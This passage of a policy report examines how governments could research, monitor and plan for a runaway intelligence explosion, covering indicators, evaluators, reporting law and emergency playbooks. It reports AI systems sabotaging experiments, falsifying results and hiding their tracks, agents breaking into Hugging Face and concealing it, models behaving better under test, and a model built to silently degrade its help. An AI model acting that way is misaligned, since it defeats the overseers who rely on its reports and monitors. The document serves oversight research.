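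The two agendas do overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity. Some data would also be useful for both, such as a register of cases in which AI systems deceived their users.

### Service to AI companies

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of insisting that a godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Companies have commercial reasons to give such warnings. A company that warns that its next product might overpower governments is also telling investors how powerful the product will be. Rules for extreme dangers, such as licences and long safety tests, are also easier for a large company to meet than for a new competitor. US Vice President JD Vance shares the suspicion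 and called the companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the AI industry, however. Good wrote about it in the 1960s, when no company was trying to sell superintelligence. Some AI company employees have also begun to ask for limits on their own work. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026), more than 1,300 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026. They asked the US government to work with other countries to develop tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Clark says the supporters include senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

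In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to pace its progress and promised independent auditors the same permanent access his employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed his argument, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) concludes that critics can no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as the work of outsiders.

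The offer to give an auditor permanent access is better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone, because the auditor may find something embarrassing. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop.

Some of the companies' actions also seem inconsistent with their warnings. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. In *AI #191*, Zvi says a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had taken to Congress is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a similar proposal. Competition explains some of this behaviour, because a company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and staff. Its leaders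 could sincerely want a rule that binds every company and still lobby for a mild one.

A claim can be both profitable and true, so people's motives can't settle whether the danger is real. Commercial interest matters more when judging the evidence, and a study that merely repeated the companies' own automation figures would deserve O'Sullivan's suspicion.

### Encouragement to race

A government that learns how much an intelligence explosion could add to its power may decide to start one first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what a country might gain: cyberweapons that suddenly destroy another country's infrastructure, sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines, and missile defences that remove an enemy's ability to strike back. The paper says that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors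 were ...".

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to discourage a race. They argue that rivals would sabotage any project that came close to such dominance, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Because each side knows this, neither should try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such threats could lead to military escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

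Readers can also accept the description of the prize and ignore the advice. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the premise that AI is unlike earlier inventions and concludes that the United States and its allies must keep control of it. An American executive order of November 2025 compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." But research on runaway AI is at most a partial cause of this attitude. The White House's AI adviser justified the race by America's economic and military lead, which a government can want without believing in an intelligence explosion.

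The effect of a study depends on what it measures. Suppose two rival states value getting superintelligence first, under control, at 100, and value seeing the other get it first at −100. Losing control costs each of them 300. If both are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first and there is a 5 per cent chance that people lose control. If one state hurries while the other stays careful, its chance of being first (provided nobody loses control) rises to 70 per cent, but the chance of losing control rises too. The hurrying state can then expect:

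| Chance of losing control if one state hurries | Value of hurrying | Value of staying careful |
|---|---|---|
| Officials ignore it | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 300 = 6 | −15 |
| 20% | 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 300 = −28 | −15 |

Officials who read only about the prize will race. Those who also learn that haste raises the danger above about 16 per cent will not, even if they care only about their own state. If haste raises the danger to 10 per cent, each state gains by hurrying alone, but if both hurry, neither gains an advantage and each can expect a payoff of −30, twice as bad as if both had been careful. In that case research cannot prevent the race by itself, but it can show both governments why they would benefit from an agreement that each could check.

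The example's numbers are invented, but other sources support its argument. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, warns that the countries leading an arms race could lose control of their own military systems. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks while competing over almost everything else. Sharing findings about loss of control with a rival is therefore safer than sharing findings about decisive weapons, and probably more useful.

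### Policies built on the extreme case

Narayanan and Kapoor have called estimates of the probability of catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue more broadly that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and people keep control of important decisions. If they are right, laws written for runaway intelligence could do damage.

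Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). If superintelligence is the danger, these rules help because a government can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. If AI is a normal technology, the same rules concentrate power in a few companies and make many products depend on one model, so a single flaw exposes all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to limit and absorb harm from any source. But some resilience measures, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

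The conflict is real, but it affects fewer measures than one might expect. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined the authors of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement, to list what they could all support. The first three rows below come from that list, and the last two are measures that divide the two sides:

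| Measure | Use if AI is a normal technology | Use if a runaway is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Expose ordinary failures and misuse | Expose deception and escapes |
| Technical experts in government | Better rules and purchasing | Faster recognition of an explosion |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Fewer accidents | Less for an AI system to seize |
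| Licences and bans on open-weight models | Harmful: fewer competitors and a single point of failure | Helpful: fewer developers to watch |
| Open model releases | Helpful: more competition and stronger defences | Harmful: nobody can recall a dangerous model |

Both groups also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. The European policy group CFG applied a similar test in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* and found twenty policies that performed well in all five of its scenarios.

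Narayanan and Kapoor play down the danger, but they also make an argument for research. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further observation could show whether it is, as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rejects treating such risks as a separate category in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But even on Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, research can settle whether a speculative risk is real.

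In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that people would remain essential to research even if AI could do every task that someone can specify, because much of the work lies between those tasks. He doubted that an intelligence explosion was close. But he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, could upset the balance of control, and that governments would do better to regulate that loop than to limit computing power. Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on the prospects of self-improvement, among other things. The best-known critics of extreme-case policy will therefore do part of this research themselves.

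### Dangerous detail

Some research on runaway intelligence could bring it closer. To find out whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion, researchers may have to test how well AI systems improve other AI systems, and a successful experiment might also show others how to do it. But the word "only" is too strong in the title of Scientific American's opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, because nobody can build a better model from a count of past incidents or the records of an emergency exercise.

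The findings that deserve secrecy are a narrower set, which includes new training methods that would speed up self-improvement, unrepaired security holes that an AI agent used to escape, and the exact questions in tests for deception, since developers might accidentally train future models on them. There is also wide agreement on guarding model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who copies them has the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want the weights better protected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check their work.

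Secrecy can also do harm. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would silently give less effective help with some requests, partly out of concern about self-improving AI. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down other people's research, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Even a rare hidden restriction can cast doubt on a lot of honest work, because a scientist whose experiment fails cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the model's help had been restricted.

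Secrecy also hides mistakes like those outsiders found in the published collider reviews. Software engineers have a workable compromise for security flaws. They first tell the people who can fix a flaw, then publish the details after the repair. Researchers studying runaway scenarios could similarly publish their conclusions and confidence levels at once, show dangerous details to independent reviewers, and set a date to reconsider what they have withheld.

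### Delay

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere and argues that slower development would not address the threat (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). In the UK, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill to that effect on 8 September 2026, and more than 70 parliamentarians soon urged the prime minister to adopt it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to stop waiting and act before "another warning shot".

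Others share his impatience. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, complains in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute "only conducts research" and tests models that companies volunteer, so it cannot defend anyone. The writer Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) that uncertainty once excused political inaction but no longer does. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and warns in the full title that the answers will come too late.

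Value-of-information reasoning partly supports them. In the earlier worked example, a government should prepare without waiting for the study if the probability is above 8.4 per cent. A ban costs far more than that preparation, so its threshold would be higher, but 50 per cent would probably exceed it. Someone who shares Irving's estimate is right not to wait. But many informed people don't share it, and legislators have to decide without knowing who is right.

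Research and restriction also depend on each other. Miotti would forbid superintelligence while allowing other AI for defence, science and business, so someone has to define the boundary between them. He wants countries to verify compliance through their control of chips and computing power, which requires ways of measuring both. Browne and Hunt support a prohibition that would last until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe, and in *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks developers to halt until they have clear evidence of safety. Neither condition could be met without research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined research and restriction in a bill of September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee the technology.

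Studying runaway AI competes with restricting it for legislators' time, and politicians who don't want to act can appoint a commission instead. Tobacco companies kept calling for more research into smoking and cancer long after scientists had established the link. Miotti, who discusses comparisons with tobacco regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, has reason to worry about a repeat. An open-ended inquiry into runaway AI could delay restrictions even if its members didn't intend it to.

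### Safeguards

A government can guard against most of these harms when it sets up the work. It should fund the study with new money, not money taken from programmes on present harms, and publish what it spends on both each year. Those accounts would also provide evidence about budgets, which survey experiments cannot. Company staff would have to provide data and correct factual errors. But people with no financial stake in the companies should write the conclusions and mark which figures outsiders have reproduced.

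Researchers who estimate the advantage of reaching superintelligence first should also publish, in the same document, how much they think haste raises the chance of losing control. They should check how each recommendation would work out if AI develops gradually, and name anyone it would hurt in that case. Their findings should be public unless a named reviewer outside the companies agrees that a specific detail is dangerous.

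Before the study begins, ministers should guard against delay by setting a reporting date within months, listing the measures that will go ahead whatever the study finds, and stating which results would lead them to restrict development.

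## What should be monitored, and who can see it?

The first signs of an intelligence explosion would probably appear inside an AI company, in systems that only its staff use. When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors soon find out what it can do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders can't learn this way about internal deployment, where a company uses its own system in-house. Internal systems can also be riskier than released ones. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system change the company's code or launch training runs.

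Outsiders therefore see progress late. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated that its AI progress had recently sped up by a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR got 1.9 when it added scores from models Anthropic had not released. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

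An early-warning indicator is a measurement that should change before a runaway scenario or as one begins. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report indicators of whether an intelligence explosion could happen, whether one has begun, and whether people are losing oversight of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 indicators and how each could mislead.

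### Signs that an explosion is possible

To estimate r, the returns to research effort, more accurately, researchers need to know how companies divide their research money among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that do research, according to Chan and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill had to guess that about two-thirds goes on compute. The companies' accountants know the real figure, and could report it as a capital share:

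capital share = research spending on compute ÷ total research spending × 100

The capital share should rise as AI systems take over work from people, but it can also rise for other reasons, such as higher chip prices. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on compute, a capital share of 67 per cent. If chip prices rise by half and the company buys as many as before, the share rises to 75 per cent without any automation.

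A breakdown of what the chips are doing is more informative. If AI agents inside the company use more and more compute relative to paying customers, the company is probably automating its research and not just growing. The breakdown would also help show whether experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow, which affects whether a shortage of chips could stop an intelligence explosion. Companies track their compute closely because they have to reserve hardware months ahead. But their categories differ, and a company that wanted to hide its automation could record the agents' work as "experiments". Compute figures are among the most commercially sensitive on the list, and in 2024 many frontier developers stopped publishing how much compute they use for training.

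Work piles up at a bottleneck, so queues can show where one is. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Software that logged how researchers spend their days could reveal such a shift, because they would write less code and check more of it. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, though, and staff may reasonably dislike being watched.

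Tests of research skill can give the earliest warning, since they measure what AI systems could do before a company assigns them research. Most existing tests cover programming, and few cover choosing which ideas to pursue. The tests also quickly become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the top of all of Anthropic's hacking tests. A more revealing experiment is to give the same tasks to people alone, AI systems alone, and people working with AI. If the mixed team no longer beats the AI systems, people are adding little. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers as subjects, and the results depend on how skilled those researchers are.

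### Signs that an explosion has begun

The most direct sign would be a jump in the pace of progress. One measure is compute efficiency, which doubles if a company needs half as much computation as last year to reach the same test score. But, as with the estimates of r, gains from bigger training runs can be mistaken for gains from better ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Compute efficiency also doesn't measure the best score anyone can reach, which may stay flat while lower scores take less computation to reach.

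The number of researchers at a company is a poor guide to how close an intelligence explosion is. While some step still needs people, AI makes each of them more valuable, so a company could keep hiring until shortly before an explosion, even as it automates its work.

Companies can easily ask staff how much AI speeds up their work, but the answers are hard to trust. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

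### What Anthropic's 26 per cent measures

The best-known indicator so far is Anthropic's index of research led by its models, which rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The index counts only work that AI systems completed with high-level supervision. It excludes work led by a researcher who used Claude as an assistant, however much time Claude saved.

Anthropic said in its September post on the index that it had used its own models to rate the work. This is cheap and consistent, but a newer model might give the same piece of work a higher rating than an older one. Outsiders could check for this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by having the newest model rate the March work again.

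Even a perfectly rated index would not measure acceleration. If the AI-led 26 per cent of the work took no time and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's estimate for October was higher, at roughly double the earlier pace, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still made progress mainly with AI assistance, which the index leaves out. The index could also overstate the effect, because AI agents may run thousands of extra experiments that nobody would have paid a person to do. These would raise the AI-led share even if they taught the company almost nothing.

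The same simple model shows why the index could fail as an alarm. Progress might take off when the index is already close to 100 per cent, with little room left to rise. An increase from 26 to 35 per cent lifts the maximum speed from 1.35 to 1.54 times the old pace, while the same nine-point increase from 90 to 99 per cent lifts it from 10 to 100 times.

METR tried to measure the acceleration directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent 11 weeks examining test scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about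 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

The estimate is fragile. It runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The tests favour tasks with clear answers, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Two years of progress in one year falls short of an intelligence explosion, but the early stage of one might look like this, and outsiders could not have measured it from released models alone.

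### Signs that people are losing oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the checking that AI research needs and the checking it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work to check and leaving companies with fewer employees who understand it.

One way to monitor the gap is to ask what role AI played each time managers approve a major decision, such as a large training run. An AI system may have proposed the options, or made a recommendation that people adopted unchanged. Researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. A list of the actions that AI systems may take without approval is easier to compile, but what happens in practice may differ from it. An auditor should therefore compare the list with the approval logs, because an engineer who approves 200 requests an hour isn't reviewing them.

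Companies can also randomly sample AI-written code and analysis, look for faults, and record how long each fault went unnoticed. If the fault rate rises while people review the work as carefully as before, the systems need closer checking. This works better for code than for science, where experts may disagree about what counts as a fault and mistakes can surface years later.

The most obvious indicator is the number of times AI systems try to sabotage experiments, falsify results or hide what they have done. Unfortunately, a company can count only the attempts it catches. It can partly correct for this by instructing a model to attempt sabotage in a sealed copy of its systems and measuring how often its monitors notice. For example:

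| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempts caught | 40 | 30 |
| Share of staged attempts caught | 80% | 50% |
| Estimated real attempts | 50 | 60 |

The company would report a 25 per cent fall in incidents even though attempts had risen by 20 per cent. The correction is rough, because a model that follows orders to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do.

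The number of incidents reported depends on how loss of control is defined as well as on what monitors detect. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under a stricter definition, even the break-in would not count. A useful incident register would record what each system did, what permission it had, how staff found out and how much harm was possible, so that readers could apply their own definition.

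### What the law requires companies to report

Kwon and Casper compared the main rules as they stood in January 2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules reach internal use | When a large developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company | The same, for models with some link to New York | Probably when a company puts a system into service for its own use, unless its sole purpose is scientific research |
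| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | The same | A high-level safety framework; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Companies must report serious incidents even if they never release the model |
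| Who decides that a model has changed enough to reassess or disclose | The company, by its own criteria | The company, by its own criteria | The company, if it thinks its safety case no longer holds |

Neither American state defines "extensively". Companies also decide what counts as a material change, which leaves another gap because internal systems tend to change a little at a time. A company could assess a model in January, retrain it slightly every day in February and give it new tools each week, without any single change seeming large enough to report. The quarterly summary would come later, but it contains the company's conclusions and not the test data behind them, and neither state can independently check it.

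New York requires large developers to register every two years, so officials at least know whom to ask. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on critical risks if they report a danger. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. However, its ban on unapproved deployment applies only when a system leaves the company, so officials may not know about internal systems whose records they could demand.

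Later in 2026, Chan and colleagues still found that mandatory reporting either did not adequately cover AI research inside companies or did not say which indicators to report. The public knows that the AI-led share of Anthropic's research rose to 26 per cent only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Quarterly reports would also be too infrequent in an intelligence explosion. If progress became ten times faster, each quarter would bring as much progress as two and a half years do at today's pace.

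### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several companies have published safety frameworks that say when a model's ability to improve AI calls for stronger precautions. As of March 2026, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, the thresholds were quite different:

- **Anthropic** looked at the result. Its threshold was the compression of two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year.
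- **OpenAI** looked at the help a model gives. A model reached the "High" level if it was worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.
- **Google DeepMind** looked at potential. It recommended strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

Anthropic's version is the easiest to test, but a company can confirm the speed-up only after it has happened. OpenAI's requires someone to imagine how its researchers would have worked with an assistant they never had. DeepMind's could give earlier warning, but much depends on what "significantly" means.

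Anthropic's threshold has already caused disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote after reading her colleagues' report on acceleration that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic promised its own analysis.

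Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to 2018–2024. If progress was already faster in METR's comparison period than in 2018–2024, a doubling puts Anthropic well over the threshold, but if it was slower, Anthropic may not have reached it. A threshold is much more useful if the company states in advance which measure and baseline it will use, and lets someone else judge whether it has been crossed.

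### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators outside a company can learn only a limited amount by testing its models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test.

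An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see its systems and records. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, and bank regulators place examiners in large banks. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman soon made the same promise. Later that month, their companies also signed the voluntary White House accord, which commits them to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

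Negotiations over publication were difficult. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had moved in, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilots, including one that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. The terms differ considerably:

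| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data or legal advice, and usually no details of model architecture | No internal Slack messages; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
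| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories agreed in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI refuses, which partly offsets this restriction. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

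The other three pilots are even narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will help the company's researchers examine how models work internally during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four pilots will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. As OpenAI describes them, none is designed to measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research either. That is a serious omission for anyone worried about a runaway, because a model can behave well in every alignment test while the company automates its research faster than outsiders realise.

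Independence is also in doubt at both companies. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

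Anthropic's arrangement is stronger, but six people can't follow everything at a company of that size. Both arrangements also depend on the company's consent. A bank can't send its examiners away, and a law could give AI evaluators the same protection and make monitoring the automation indicators part of their job.

### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

Some indicators are easy to collect. Companies already have records of their headcount, their spending on compute and the permissions they give AI agents, and staff surveys take minutes. Logging researchers' time or tracing faults to AI-written work requires new software, and staging sabotage requires a realistic copy of the company's systems. It makes sense to require the easy measures from every frontier developer now and to develop the harder ones at one or two companies first.

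Secrecy is a harder problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, because rivals would want a list of the methods that speed up AI research. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR alone to judge evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

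A second evaluator or a government institute could examine the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest that governments collect figures confidentially and publish totals for the industry. But there are so few frontier developers that they may be able to work out each other's figures from the totals. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

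Companies might also skew their numbers in either direction. Those that fear regulation have a reason to understate automation, while a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, has a reason to make its AI look productive. Auditors should therefore be as suspicious of high automation figures as of low ones.

A monitoring system with many indicators will produce false alarms. Suppose a government watches five, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year. If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. In the earlier worked example, a false-alarm rate of roughly that size made the study worthless. If officials wait for two alarms, the chance of a false warning falls to about 8 per cent. They would still catch a real intelligence explosion 99 per cent of the time if each indicator had an 80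 per cent chance of detecting it.

Real indicators are not independent, because several would draw on the same company's records, and one error or one dishonest manager could keep all of those from raising an alarm. Officials should therefore require the two alarms to come from different kinds of source, such as a company's compute accounts and an embedded evaluator's own tests. Waiting for a second alarm also takes time, and most of the indicators record automation that has already happened. One alarm should be enough to justify a closer look, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and the more disruptive steps in an emergency plan can wait for the second.

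## What plans would be needed, and how can they be tested?

A warning is of little use to officials who have no plan for responding to it. New York gives AI companies up to 72 hours to report a serious incident. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, AI would advance about as much in those three days as it now does in a month, and officials without a plan would only then start to work out who was in charge. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare plans in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

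Chatham House (2026) points out that lasting international rules have usually followed a disaster. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. An AI crisis could similarly make governments briefly willing to accept measures they had long resisted. If that willingness lasts only days, they will only have time to sign agreements drafted beforehand.

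Companies already have to report some AI incidents, but The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but officials need more than a list to know whom to call.

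Two reports come closest to a complete plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe study, covers detection, escalation and containment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, concentrates on preventing incidents by limiting what AI systems can do, and calls for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. Neither is a finished plan, but they show which decisions have to be made first.

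### Deciding when to act

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent way for companies to pass warnings upwards. These gaps delay the response in a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues put senior officials through a simulated wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) reports that the officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding.

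Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and sorted the scenarios in them by how much harm they involve and how hard it would be to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm, but too little for American agencies to count it as a national event, and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
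- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which they take to mean human extinction.

An emergency plan is mainly useful for the second degree, because nobody would be left to carry it out after the third. The scale leaves out the case in which people survive but never regain control, because Stix and colleagues found such disempowerment too uncertain to place on it.

Damage is also a poor trigger, because an AI agent could secretly copy itself to a thousand servers without yet causing any. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a five-level warning scale that relies more on behaviour. Level 3 means several incidents with the same pattern in different places. Signs of level 4 include deliberate concealment and three or more indicators in a single case. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The agents that broke into Hugging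 Face tried to hide their tracks, which is a sign of level 4, though this happened during a test rather than in ordinary use.

A plan could attach a different action to each stage of evidence, so that nobody has to choose between ignoring a warning and declaring a national emergency. For example:

| Evidence | First step | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator crosses its threshold | Inspect within 24 hours and preserve all records | The regulator |
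| A different kind of source confirms it | Pause the affected work for 72 hours | A named official |
| AI agents are running beyond their operators' reach | Declare an emergency and alert other countries | The head of government |

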